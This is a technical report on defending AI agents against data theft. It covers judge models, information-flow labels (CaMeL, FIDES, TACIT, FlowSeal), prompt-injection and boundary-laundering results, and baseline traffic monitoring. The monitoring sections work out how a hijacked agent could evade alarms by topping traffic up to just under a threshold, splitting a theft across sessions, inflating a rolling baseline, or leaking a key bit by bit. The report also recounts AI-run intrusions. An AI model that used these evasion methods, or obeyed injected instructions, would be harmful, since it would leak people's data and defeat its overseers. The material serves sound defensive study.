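Anthropic uses a judge model on a large scale in Claude Code's auto mode, where it checks the agent's actions in place of a human. According to the website gu-log (2026), which summarises Anthropic's first evaluation, the full check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions and missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic cases of data theft. The first stage alone missed 1.8% of the thefts but blocked 8.5% of the real actions. If errors are independent, the full check's 0.4% error rate would cause at least one wrong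 block in 18% of harmless 50-action sessions.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports later tests with Apollo Research, an AI safety company that planted synthetic attacks, including data theft, in records of real coding work. After Anthropic improved auto mode's check, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate study, 1,053 paid testers each received one plainly dangerous command to approve or refuse. They refused 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. The check still misses some attacks, so it can't guarantee that no data leaves, but it is a large improvement on people who click through prompts.

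Results can be much worse on other tasks. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test on jobs such as deleting old branches and restarting services. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped and wrongly blocked 19.8% of the others. Only 160 of the 253 actions reached auto mode's judge, but even among those, it missed 70.3% of the harmful ones. The test did not involve data theft, and a language model did much of the grading.

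A judge also needs facts that are not in the message. Anthropic's check now determines whether a code repository is public, private or trusted before the agent uploads anything to it, because the same upload can be routine or a leak depending on the destination. When the support agent e-mails an invoice, the judge would have to use the customer database to check that the address belongs to the customer named on the invoice.

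## Experiments on labels that follow data through an agent

If the database labels each invoice with the people who may receive it, the e-mail tool only has to compare that list with the recipients, and no judge has to work out whose invoice a message contains. Under information-flow control, the same check also covers everything the agent makes from the invoice, including a paraphrase that a DLP filter would miss.

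### How labels combine

The computer scientist Dorothy Denning set out the theory in 1976. She arranged security labels in a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a join. The join is the least strict label that is at least as strict as both. Data made from several sources takes the join of their labels, so a report that mixes public and secret figures is labelled secret.

A label can also list the people who may read the data. The join is then the intersection of the lists, as Costa, Köpf and colleagues explain in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). At the support company, Ana's record may go to the support staff and Ana, and Ben's to the support staff and Ben:

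{staff, Ana} ∩ {staff, Ben} = {staff}

A summary of both records may therefore go only to the staff. A summary of Ana's record alone may also go to Ana, but not to Ben or to collector.example. Reader lists cover the case where a stranger uses a ticket to trick the agent into putting another customer's record in its reply, but an allowlist can't.

A separate label marks whether data is trusted. The company's own instructions are trusted, tickets are untrusted because strangers write them, and anything made from both is untrusted. Costa and colleagues base two rules on these labels. An action with consequences, such as a refund, may go ahead only if nothing untrusted influenced it. Data may go out only if every recipient is on its reader list. The reader rule alone doesn't prevent a hijack, but it limits what a hijacked agent can disclose.

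### Non-interference

The strictest goal in this field is non-interference, which means that secret data has no effect on anything an outsider can see. Suppose the company runs its agent on two databases that differ only in secret data. If an outsider sees the same behaviour both times, and this holds for every such pair of databases, the outsider can't learn anything secret by watching the agent.

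Labels on content don't prevent leaks through implicit flows, in which secret data affects the agent's choice of action rather than the content of a message. Suppose the agent looks up a parcel at the courier's site only if the customer has paid. The courier can then infer from the lookup that the customer paid, even if the parcel number is public.

Costa and colleagues decided against non-interference because it would let the agent make hardly any visible tool calls after reading something secret. They instead prove a weaker property, explicit secrecy. Let g be the operations that the agent performed, and let d₁ and d₂ be two databases with the same public data. Explicit secrecy requires that g(d₁) and g(d₂) also have the same public data. Because g is the same in both cases, the property doesn't cover leaks that occur when the agent would have chosen different operations for d₂. An agent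 can therefore satisfy explicit secrecy while leaking the access key one bit at a time through repeated choices of which of two harmless pages to fetch.

### Labels that accumulate and data that has to leave

A language model can mix anything in its context into its next output, so the safe assumption is that every output depends on everything the model has read. Under that assumption, labels become stricter as a session goes on. If the support agent handles Ana's ticket and then Ben's in one session, everything it writes afterwards is for staff only, and it isn't allowed to tell Ben even when the shop opens. Starting a new session for each ticket would solve that problem, but the agent still couldn't issue a refund, because the request comes from an untrusted ticket.

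Costa and colleagues mention a remedy from other researchers, which is to find the messages that influenced an answer and regenerate it from those alone. The new answer can then carry a less strict label.

Some data also has to go to people outside its reader list. For example, the courier needs a parcel number from Ana's record. Allowing such a transfer is called declassification, and it requires a new decision about who may receive the data, which the labels were supposed to settle. Depending on the agent design, a fixed rule, a person or another model makes that decision.

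### CaMeL and FIDES

Two systems from 2025, Google DeepMind's CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES, address accumulating labels by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. Both build on Willison's "Dual LLM" proposal, in which one model plans and a second model without tools reads the untrusted text.

In CaMeL, as Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues describe it in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), the planning model sees only the trusted request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a Python program before any data arrives. For a support ticket, the program might have four steps:

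1. Take the sender's address from the ticket.
2. Fetch the record that belongs to that address.
3. Have the second model draft an answer from the ticket and the record.
4. E-mail the draft to the sender.

An interpreter outside both models runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks the company's rules before every tool call. A hidden instruction to open collector.example can spoil the draft but can't add a fifth step to the program. If the program branches, for example between refunds and complaints, the attacker can still influence which branch runs.

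The planner has to write code for data it hasn't seen, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of each tool's output format, as CaMeL's developers had done.

FIDES plans one step at a time. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation so far, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or have an isolated model answer a question about it. It can also read the variable, but the whole conversation then takes on the stricter label. A policy engine outside the model checks the labels against the rules before each tool call.

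FIDES can also base declassification on the form of an answer. The planner can restrict the isolated model to yes or no or to a fixed list of options, or it can allow free text, and the label records which. "Does this ticket ask for a refund?" has a one-bit answer, so the company might let that answer influence a refund but bar free text from doing so, because free text could contain a whole malicious instruction. Such a rule also needs a limit on the number of questions, because 256 yes/no answers can reveal the access key.

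### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals in simulated office, banking, Slack and travel settings. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), Odersky, Zhao and colleagues reproduce CaMeL's results for two models. With OpenAI's o4-mini, one of 963 attacks succeeded, and CaMeL's task completion rate ranged from 62.5% in banking to 81.4% in office work. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, no attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 1.4% of the travel tasks. These percentages appear to count tasks completed during attacks.

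FIDES stopped every attack in the benchmark when its policy checks were on. Attacks succeeded when the checks were off, so hiding data in variables is not enough on its own. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a simple agent under the same rules with GPT-4o, and 16% more with o1. With the checks off for both agents, FIDES completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the simple agent because of its extra machinery.

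Earlier evaluations found that systems of this kind lost up to 30% of tasks compared with undefended agents. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, object that real agents without labels don't run freely either, because they ask a person to approve each consequential action. A fair comparison should count those approvals. They did this for four agents that used OpenAI's o3-mini:

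| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Approvals needed, all completed tasks together |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agent that asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Simple agent with labels | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | About 17 |

Prudentia, Kolluri and colleagues' extension of FIDES, gives the planner the labels and rules so it can avoid steps that would need approval. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8) and completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

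Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data, which makes it trusted. If a harmless e-mail lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But a user who overlooks an eleventh, malicious job in the list approves that too. Prudentia has no such shortcut for secret data, because Kolluri and colleagues thought the right decision depended too much on the situation. A person therefore has to approve each transfer that breaks the rules.

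The counts are based on the assumption that people approve the right things. Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so cutting unnecessary prompts is valuable, but the remaining prompts are a weak safeguard.

### Agents that call other agents

Labels can get lost when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The applicant database contained a hidden request to e-mail the data to an outside address. The first agent fetched the data correctly, and the coordinating agent pasted the summary into the instruction "Send this summary to Julie", which it gave to the third agent. The third agent's planner treated the whole instruction as trusted, so it followed the hidden request and sent the e-mail.

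Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that, under mild assumptions, every system of two or more such agents is vulnerable for some request if any of its tools returns untrusted data. This is because a user can always ask for something that requires one agent to build another's instructions from a tool's output.

Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives each call between agents one field for instructions and another for data. The interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and labels travel with the data. They adapted AgentDojo to teams of agents and ran 949 attacks on each model in each arrangement:

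| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All the attacks that got past CaMeL in individual agents used boundary laundering. The zero success rate against an unprotected GPT-5.5 applies to a fixed set of attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large test in which attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model.

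On 112 industrial maintenance and monitoring tasks from another benchmark, AssetOpsBench, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. An operator of these two models would therefore see a noticeable drop in completed tasks in exchange for protection against attacks that rarely or never worked in the test. The argument for accepting that drop is that CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on the model's ability to detect an attack.

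The experiments show that attackers couldn't add steps to the agents' plans. They left out rules about who may receive data, so they don't show how many ordinary tasks would fail if those rules were also enforced.

### A model that decides what may leave

An outsider may also obtain data through an ordinary request. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, tested this with personal assistants that held private information about someone. In one scenario, an assistant has access to a man's mental health diagnosis, and his former wife wants it. She can try three approaches:

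- She creates a shared page and asks the assistant to fill in its section.
- She lists true and invented facts about the man and asks the assistant to delete the wrong ones. The assistant writes nothing secret, but the entries it leaves are the true ones.
- She asks by e-mail for a reply that says only "completed", while a shared page tells the assistant to write the details there.

Shim and colleagues' defence, FlowSeal, starts with a list of sensitive records, their owners and their permitted recipients. Software outside the model logs which records the assistant reads and intercepts everything it tries to write or share. If the recipient is neither approved nor banned, a separate model compares the proposed message with those records and outputs only "SAFE" or "BLOCKED". The labels determine when this check runs and which records it covers, but the separate model decides whether to declassify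 the data.

| Attack | Sensitive items leaked with a privacy prompt | With FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Shared page | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Deleting wrong entries | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Two channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

The privacy prompt was a detailed set of instructions that an automated search had produced against earlier attacks. In a smaller test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the deletion attack leaked 34.7% of items with another defence in place and none with FlowSeal.

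FlowSeal's assistant completed 72.4% of harmless requests, compared with 44.7% under the privacy prompt. When the data's owner was willing to consent, it completed 32.7% of the permitted disclosures, while the other defences completed 61.0% to 85.6%. It did worse mainly because it asked for consent less often. FlowSeal raised the cost per run from $0.092 to $0.109 and latency by 37%.

Shim and colleagues also replaced the checking model with fixed answers. The assistant completed no harmless requests when the answer was always "BLOCKED", and 24.9% of items leaked in the shared-page attack when it was always "SAFE". FlowSeal's usefulness therefore depends heavily on the accuracy of a language model, and its formal proof doesn't cover that model's mistakes. Rewording is the main cause of missed leaks. The study also excluded prompt injection, so it didn't test whether an attacker could make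 the checker answer "SAFE" by planting text in a message.

Shim and colleagues say that FIDES leaves enforcement to the language model, which would expose it to the same attacks. They didn't run FIDES, and their description doesn't match Costa and colleagues' design, in which the policy engine is separate from the model.

### Checking an agent's program before it runs

CaMeL and FIDES trust the planning model and the user, but Odersky and colleagues assume that the agent's model may be working for the attacker. In their system, TACIT, the agent acts by writing programs in Scala, and a compiler checks each program before it runs.

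Sensitive files arrive in a wrapper called "Classified". The agent's program can transform the contents only with pure functions, which compute a result but can't write a file, open a connection or print anything. The result stays in the wrapper. The compiler rejects any program that would send the contents elsewhere. If the agent prints a wrapped value, it sees only asterisks, while the user sees the real text on a separate screen output. The program can also pass a wrapped document to a trusted local model, which returns a wrapped summary.

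Odersky and colleagues tested this on a software project with a folder of secrets. They combined 12 ordinary tasks with 10 injection attacks each, and added 11 requests that asked for secrets directly or under a pretext:

| Model | Trials without a leak, secrets wrapped | Trials without a leak, secrets unwrapped |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 131 of 131 | 129 of 131 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 131 of 131 | 120 of 131 |

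Without the wrapper, MiniMax revealed secrets in response to 8 of the 11 direct or disguised requests. Sonnet still completed 99.2% of the ordinary tasks with the wrapper on, and MiniMax completed 90.0%.

Agents that wrote Scala instead of making ordinary tool calls completed about as many tasks on two other benchmarks. Completion rates rose by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points in simulated customer service and fell from 43.3% to 41.7% in software repair. In customer service, at most 7.9% of the programs needed another attempt after a compiler error, and compiling usually took less than a second.

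On AgentDojo, one of TACIT's 1,926 trials counted as a successful attack, because the agent quoted a hotel review that contained the attacker's recommendation. Odersky and colleagues describe TACIT's task completion rates as comparable to CaMeL's, but the two differed widely in some tests. With o4-mini, TACIT completed 52.9% of office tasks and 47.6% of Slack tasks, while CaMeL completed 81.4% and 68.6%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT completed 64.3% of travel tasks and CaMeL completed 1.4%.

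The wrapper also makes it harder to release data to people entitled to see it. A support agent has to send Ana details from her own record, so the company would need to write a trusted function that unwraps a reply and sends it only to the record's owner. Odersky and colleagues leave such declassification rules to future work.

### Rules inside the database

A database can enforce some rules before the agent receives any data. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025) proposes a small policy language called FlowGuard for this purpose. An administrator might require every row of a public report to combine data from at least three people. When an agent submits a query, FlowGuard rewrites it so that the database also counts the people behind each row and drops rows with fewer than three. Another rule can withhold any text that nobody has checked for malicious instructions.

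These rules can depend on how a query combines data, which ordinary access rights can't express. An agent might be allowed to read every customer's spending but not to publish the average for a town with one customer.

Summers and colleagues measured the overhead of enforcing a single rule, a minimum number of contributing rows, on part of TPC-H, a standard set of database queries. Most queries took about as long as they did without the rule. Methods that first record the full origin of every result had at least ten times the overhead. The experiment involved no agents or attacks, so it does not show how well the rule protects data.

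Each rule applies to one query at a time, so the combined results of several queries can reveal what the rule protects. Suppose one query shows that four customers in a town spent €1,000 in total, and a second shows that three of them spent €700. Both results meet the minimum of three customers, but the difference shows that the fourth spent €300. Summers and colleagues list rules that span several queries, or tools other than the database, as open problems.

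### Tools, hidden signals and wrong labels

All these guarantees hold only if every route the data can take is checked. TACIT's compiler can't track what an outside program does once the agent has started it, so Odersky and colleagues also recommend a sandbox. Labels can also be lost in storage. If the support agent saves a summary in a notes file that doesn't keep labels, a later session reads the summary as ordinary text.

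The choice of rules matters when an agent oversteps without an attacker. In Kolluri and colleagues' experiments, an agent could send data if either the recipients were on the reader list or the decision came from a trusted context. The second condition lets users deliberately share data with people who aren't on the list. But an agent that decides on its own to upload a customer's file to a public repair site may also be acting in a trusted context, in which case the rule would allow the upload. Requiring both conditions would stop it, but would also mean more approvals.

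Data can still leak through signals other than the content itself. Costa and colleagues exclude timing and the size of network packets from their proof. Odersky and colleagues note that a program could leak a bit by taking longer when a secret has a certain value. A program can also leak information by crashing for some secrets and not for others. TACIT turns errors into ordinary values that the program can wrap. CaMeL's subset of Python relies on exceptions, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends a stricter language because exceptions and other Python features prevent strong guarantees about information flow.

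The initial labels also have to be right. In these experiments, researchers assigned the labels or took them from the test setting. TACIT's secrets were in a marked folder, and FlowSeal began with a list of the records to protect. None of the studies measured how accurately a real organisation labels its data or how protection declines as labelling errors increase.

If 1% of the support company's 100,000 customer records are wrongly labelled public, 1,000 records can leave without breaking a rule. Labels that are too strict spread through the join. If 1% of documents are labelled too strictly and a report draws on 50 documents, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them makes the whole report's label too strict.

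A classifier that labels data automatically would make errors, as OpenAI's Privacy Filter did when it missed personal data. The company can avoid most of these errors in the customer database by labelling records by source, so that only staff and the customer a record describes may read it. E-mails and free-text notes are harder to label, because one message can mention several customers and the database does not state who may read it.

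## Measurements of baseline monitoring and response times

If a customer record has the wrong label, information-flow control lets it out, and traffic monitoring is the next control that might detect the transfer. Monitoring doesn't have to recognise the data, but it needs a baseline of normal traffic. How the operator builds that baseline determines how much a thief can take without raising an alarm.

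### Building a baseline

The operator first chooses whether to set a baseline for each session, identity or host. With a baseline for each session, staff can trace an alarm to one ticket, but a thief can split a theft across many sessions. A baseline for each identity catches the split theft because it adds up everything that happens under one account, but if all the support agents share an account, it can't show which of them is responsible. A baseline for each host also counts traffic from programs the agent started.

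Some systems compare a unit with its peers as well as with its own past. *ProvAgent* (2026), which profiles activity on host machines, uses a language model to compare each suspicious item with the most similar known item and with harmless items of the same type. It instructs the model to treat a mismatch as an anomaly only if the mismatched behaviour is itself suspicious.

Common features to measure are bytes sent, destinations the monitored unit has never contacted before, the timing of requests, and the content of DNS lookups. Internal activity can help too. The 26 anomaly types in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) include a service that calls another service's function for the first time, and a task that keeps retrying an outside address after the egress policy has dropped its traffic. The second can be detected only where an egress policy is in place.

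For bytes per hour, the statistical model can be as simple as a mean and a standard deviation, perhaps with separate values for nights and weekends. For destinations, a list of those already seen may be enough. The operator then sets an alarm threshold and decides how to update the baseline as normal activity changes.

### A leak below the threshold

Suppose a long-running support session sends an average of 2 MB an hour, with a standard deviation of 1 MB, and the company sets the alarm at 5 MB. If the hourly totals follow a bell curve, a harmless session sets off the alarm about once every 740 hours.

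A hijacked agent that added a fixed 3 MB to every hour's traffic would average 5 MB an hour and set off the alarm about half the time. But the agent could instead keep count of what it sends and top up each hour's traffic to just under 5 MB. It would then add 3 MB an hour on average, stay unflagged, and move the 100 MB customer table in about 33 hours. A thief who doesn't know the threshold might stop at 4 MB an hour to be safe, and would need about 50 hours.

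A second alarm on the daily total makes this harder. If the hours vary independently, a normal day comes to 48 MB with a standard deviation of 4.9 MB, so the company can set the daily alarm at about 63 MB. The topped-up day, at 120 MB, would trigger it. The thief can take only 15 MB a day without triggering the alarm, so copying the table takes almost a week. In practice the hours are not independent, because traffic rises in every hour of a busy day. If that raises the daily standard deviation to 15 MB, an alarm set three standard deviations above the mean, as before, would be at 93 MB, and the thief would need little more than two days.

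The thief could also hijack 34 sessions and take 3 MB from each, stealing the table in an hour without triggering any session's alarm. Only a baseline for the identity or the host would reveal the theft.

An attacker can also raise the alarm threshold if the baseline is updated regularly. Suppose the company recalculates the mean every week from traffic that raised no alarm, and keeps the threshold 3 MB above it. After the attacker tops traffic up to 5 MB for a week, the mean is 5 MB and the threshold is 8 MB. A frozen baseline avoids this but raises more false alarms as the business changes. A compromise is to let the baseline fall automatically and have a person approve any rise.

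### Unusual traffic and malicious traffic

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson set out the main objections to learned anomaly detection in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). Machine learning is good at finding things similar to its training examples. A spam filter learns from both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector learns only from normal traffic and has to treat everything else as suspect. Network traffic is so varied that harmless oddities turn up constantly. Operators also need to know whether an event is an attack, not just that it is unusual. Sommer and Paxson advised developers to keep a detector's scope narrow and to know which attack they are looking for.

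Paxson later helped build a detector with exactly that scope. In *Practical Comprehensive Bounds on Surreptitious Communication Over DNS*, Paxson, Christodorescu and colleagues (2013) asked how much information a computer could be sending to a given domain through DNS lookups. Long names and names that look like gibberish, the obvious signs of hidden data, turned out to be useless. On one day at a national laboratory, computers looked up names longer than 100 bytes 76,523 times, and software licence servers and antivirus services routinely use names that look like gibberish.

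The researchers estimated how much information DNS lookups carried by compressing the lookup data. For each computer and each registered domain, their software collects a day's lookups and compresses the sequence of names, the sequence of record types and the gaps between lookups. It uses several compression methods and keeps the smallest result. Because the compression is reversible, the result can't be smaller than the information the lookups carry, however a thief encodes it. In tests that deliberately sent files through DNS, the estimates were 5% to 11% above the true size.

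An alarm threshold of 4 kB a day per computer and domain gave analysts one or two domains to investigate in a typical week. Once an analyst cleared a domain, it went on a list and raised no further alarms. At an industrial laboratory, this reduced the number of flagged domains from 16 in the first week to 2 in a typical week. Across the three sites where the researchers could distinguish individual computers, the detector flagged 833 domains over several years. Two were tunnels that staff had set up to get free Wi-Fi, and four were malware. The share of true alarms was tiny, but analysts could check every alarm because there were so few.

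At under 4 kB a day, sending the customer table out through one domain would take 68 years. The 32-byte access key would use less than 1% of one day's allowance. A thief with 1,000 domains could send the table in 25 days. Paxson and colleagues acknowledge that spreading the data over many domains and computers could make the theft very hard to detect. Someone who takes over a domain that analysts have cleared can also avoid the alarm.

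### Tests on agents' traffic and tool calls

Recent studies of agents mostly ask a broader question than the DNS study did, and the results are correspondingly mixed.

In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded the network traffic of 3,114 agent runs on 20 tasks, from answering questions to attacking a deliberately vulnerable web shop. They trained 13 existing traffic classifiers to separate misuse from ordinary work using the size, direction and timing of packets. They hid the network addresses so the classifiers couldn't use new destinations as a clue. Because 189 of the 209 test runs were harmless, a program that never raised an alarm would have been 90.4% accurate. All 13 classifiers were more than 90% accurate, but seven of them found fewer than half of the 20 malicious runs.

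Detection depended on the kind of misuse. Four classifiers found nearly all the attacks on web applications, which produce a lot of distinctive traffic, but none of the runs in which an agent wrote malicious code or tried to evade a sandbox. On the network, those runs looked like ordinary programming. The traffic of a hijacked support agent that puts one customer's record in another customer's reply would probably look ordinary too. The classifiers were also trained on labelled examples of misuse, an advantage that a true baseline monitor lacks.

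Host logs contain more detail. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) compared two monitoring products, OpenSearch and Wazuh, with two language models on 51 anomalous and 24 normal scenarios. *StepShield* (2026) tested monitors that follow an agent's steps and are meant to intervene when it goes rogue. The table lists some of the results, but the tests differ too much for a ranking.

| Detector | What it examined | Malicious or anomalous cases found | Harmless cases flagged |
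|---|---|---|---|
| FlowLens | Agents' network traffic | 20% | 0% |
| Deep Fingerprinting | Agents' network traffic | 85% | 1.1% |
| OpenSearch | Host logs | 25.5% | 0% |
| Wazuh | Host logs | 31.4% | 4.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Host logs | 68.6% | 4.2% |
| Meta Llama | Host logs | 88.2% | 8.3% |
| Pattern-based guard | Agents' steps | 86% | 78% |
| Language model as judge | Agents' steps | 95.4% | 5.6% |

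The zero for OpenSearch comes from only 24 normal scenarios. *StepShield* calculates that 60% of its judge's alarms would be true at what it calls realistic base rates, but that figure assumes that 8.1% of runs are rogue. At the support company's much lower rate of leaks, only about one alarm in 5,900 would be true.

*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system to open a file or a connection. The study recorded 4,047 sessions of an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, with 17 kinds of attack. On the features that best separated attacks from ordinary work, the median harmless session matched the median malicious one, and the difference lay in the most extreme tenth of sessions. An alarm set far from the average can therefore catch some attacks, but it misses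 the many that fall in the middle of the normal range. System calls and the agent's own transcript each revealed attacks that the other hardly showed. The study's detectors score a session after it has finished, so they can help an investigation but can't interrupt a theft.

The clearest failure is a detector that Leong withdrew. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) studied attacks that plant an instruction in an agent's long-term memory. When the agent can get the planted text only through a logged tool call, the log of a successful theft must show a memory lookup followed by an outbound message. This pattern appeared in all 289 eligible successful attacks, but also in 24.7% to 57.6% of harmless sessions, depending on which of 13 models ran the agent, because ordinary work also involves looking something up and then sending it.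 If 1% of sessions were attacks, at most 3.85% of the alarms would be true.

Leong then tried a rule that checked the recipient, but it flagged all 129 legitimate e-mails to outside business contacts. A rule requiring both signals still flagged 45% of them. This pattern would be useless as an alarm for a support agent, which looks up a record and writes to an outsider on nearly every ticket.

*Detecting Data Exfiltration through I2P Anonymity Networks* (2026) found it much easier to detect the use of I2P, a network that conceals who is communicating with whom, than to detect exfiltration over it. The first stage of its test detected 99.70% of I2P traffic, with a false-positive rate of 0.006%. The second stage had to separate file transfers, which the study counted as exfiltration, from web browsing over I2P. It detected 92.85% of the transfers but wrongly flagged 12.57% of the browsing sessions.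 A company with no reason to use I2P can stop after the first stage, or block I2P traffic at the proxy instead of running either stage.

Results for "anomaly detection" on agents may also be unrelated to theft. *TrajAD* (2026), for example, looks for invented tool parameters and endless loops. *TraceAegis* (2025) is closer to a behavioural baseline, since it builds profiles from normal sequences of tool calls and checks later runs against them.

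### Whether agents have a stable normal

Baseline monitoring relies on harmless activity staying similar over time. *Fortifying the Agentic Web* (2025) argues that agents are in some respects more predictable than human users because they work towards programmed objectives, though it also expects them to be better at evasion. Traffic measurements provide some support for the claim about predictability. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) found that agents leave recognisable patterns in the volume and timing of encrypted traffic. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a system that identifies, with an F1 score of 0.866, which agent produced a trace.

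An observer can recognise an agent without being able to predict what it will do next. In Li and colleagues' data, the best classifier put 72.7% of runs in the right one of five fields, but two tasks from the same broad field were only about 15% closer in their mix of actions than two tasks from different fields. A baseline for "research agents" would therefore be only a little tighter than a baseline for all agents.

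A routine software upgrade can also suddenly invalidate a baseline. Dubey's monitor flagged most healthy runs after a change of language model. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that current agent frameworks don't keep the cross-session records needed to detect slow drift, and that such monitoring can't reveal a dormant backdoor.

Baseline monitoring of human employees does not set a high standard. According to *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), each employee's normal behaviour shifts over time, analysts have to retune the models by hand, and the systems still flag more harmless events than anyone can review.

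An agent's baseline is probably more stable for some jobs and some measured features than for others. The support agent's tickets all differ, but it uses the same few tools and hosts for every one, and a million sessions a day provide plenty of data about normal use. Its baseline of destinations should be much more stable than its baseline of message sizes. An open-ended research agent visits new sites every day, so a new destination is only a weak sign of data theft.

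### How quickly intruders steal data and how slowly victims notice

Annual breach reports give an idea of how much time defenders have to respond. In Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), the fastest intruders took 72 minutes to get from first access to data theft. The company's press release, republished by KBI.Media as *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), specifies that this figure is for the fastest quarter of intrusions and was 285 minutes a year earlier. Palo Alto Networks sees AI as a cause of the acceleration, but the two figures alone can't establish that, since the mix of intruders and victims may also have changed.

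Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports a median dwell time, the period before an intruder is detected, of 14 days in 2025, up from 11. According to an account of the report on longform.social, dwell time was nine days when victims detected the intrusion themselves and 25 days when an outsider notified them. The same account states that intruders stole data in 40% of the cases.

Mandiant's 22-second figure, reported in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026), refers to one group of intruders passing its access to another, which may happen long before any theft.

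IBM's figure is much higher than Mandiant's. ASIS International's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports that organisations in IBM's 2026 study took a mean of 247 days to identify and contain a breach. The figure is higher partly because it includes containment and is a mean, which a few very long cases can raise substantially.

Verizon's annual report has the largest sample, with over 31,000 incidents and 22,000 confirmed breaches according to ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026). Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of breaches began with an exploited software flaw, overtaking stolen credentials for the first time. Monitoring by identity may miss these intruders, because they may never log in under an employee's account.

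Palo Alto Networks and Mandiant count intrusions they investigated, IBM counts breaches it studied, and Verizon combines its own cases with those of partners such as the Center for Internet Security, which has contributed for 13 years (*Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, 2026). Victims may never call for help about an intrusion that an automatic shutdown stopped in its first minute, and an intrusion that nobody has noticed can't appear in any sample. The figures therefore describe serious, discovered incidents, mostly on ordinary company networks.

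Even so, they are a useful check on the volume limits. If a theft of the model weights starts soon after the intruder arrives, a company with Mandiant's median dwell time would notice too late under a 10 Mbit/s limit, because the weights would be out in 9.3 days. Under a 1 Mbit/s limit, it would notice while most of the weights were still inside. The customer table would be gone in a tenth of the median dwell time, even through the slow leak that stays below the hourly alarm.

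### Intrusions run largely by AI

In 2025, Anthropic described two campaigns in which intruders used Claude Code to carry out most of the attack. In August, it reported that a criminal had used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services. Claude helped the criminal break in and collect passwords, selected which data to take, and drafted ransom demands, some for more than $500,000.

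In November, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code to target roughly 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out 80% to 90% of the campaign, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per target, including the choice of which data to take. At the campaign's peak, the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second. It also made mistakes, such as reporting credentials that didn't work.

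Anthropic made the 80% to 90% estimate itself, and outside security researchers complained that its report lacked the technical details they needed to check the estimate or search their own networks for the same intruders. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent about ten days investigating its extent while banning accounts and notifying victims. It could see one customer's activity against many targets, while each victim could see only the attack on itself.

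An AI-driven intruder's speed could help a victim's monitoring detect it. Several requests a second from an employee's account at night are far outside any human baseline. The same burst from an AI agent's account may look normal, which is a reason to give agents their own accounts rather than let them share those of the staff they work for.

### How long revoked access keeps working

Detection software adds little to the delay. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) reports a detector that checks an agent's planned steps in 32 milliseconds, and cites 556 to 734 milliseconds for language models used as judges. At 10 Mbit/s, about 40 customer records leave in 32 milliseconds and about 900 in 734 milliseconds.

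Revoking access can take much longer. Many services accept an access token, a signed pass with an expiry time, without asking the issuer whether it is still valid, so the token works until it expires even if the company disables the account. Tokens from Entra ID, Microsoft's service for managing accounts, last 60 to 90 minutes by default, according to Microsoft's documentation. Services that support a feature called continuous access evaluation receive a notice when an administrator disables an account or revokes its sessions. Microsoft aims for a nearly immediate response but warns that the notice can take up to 15 minutes to arrive.

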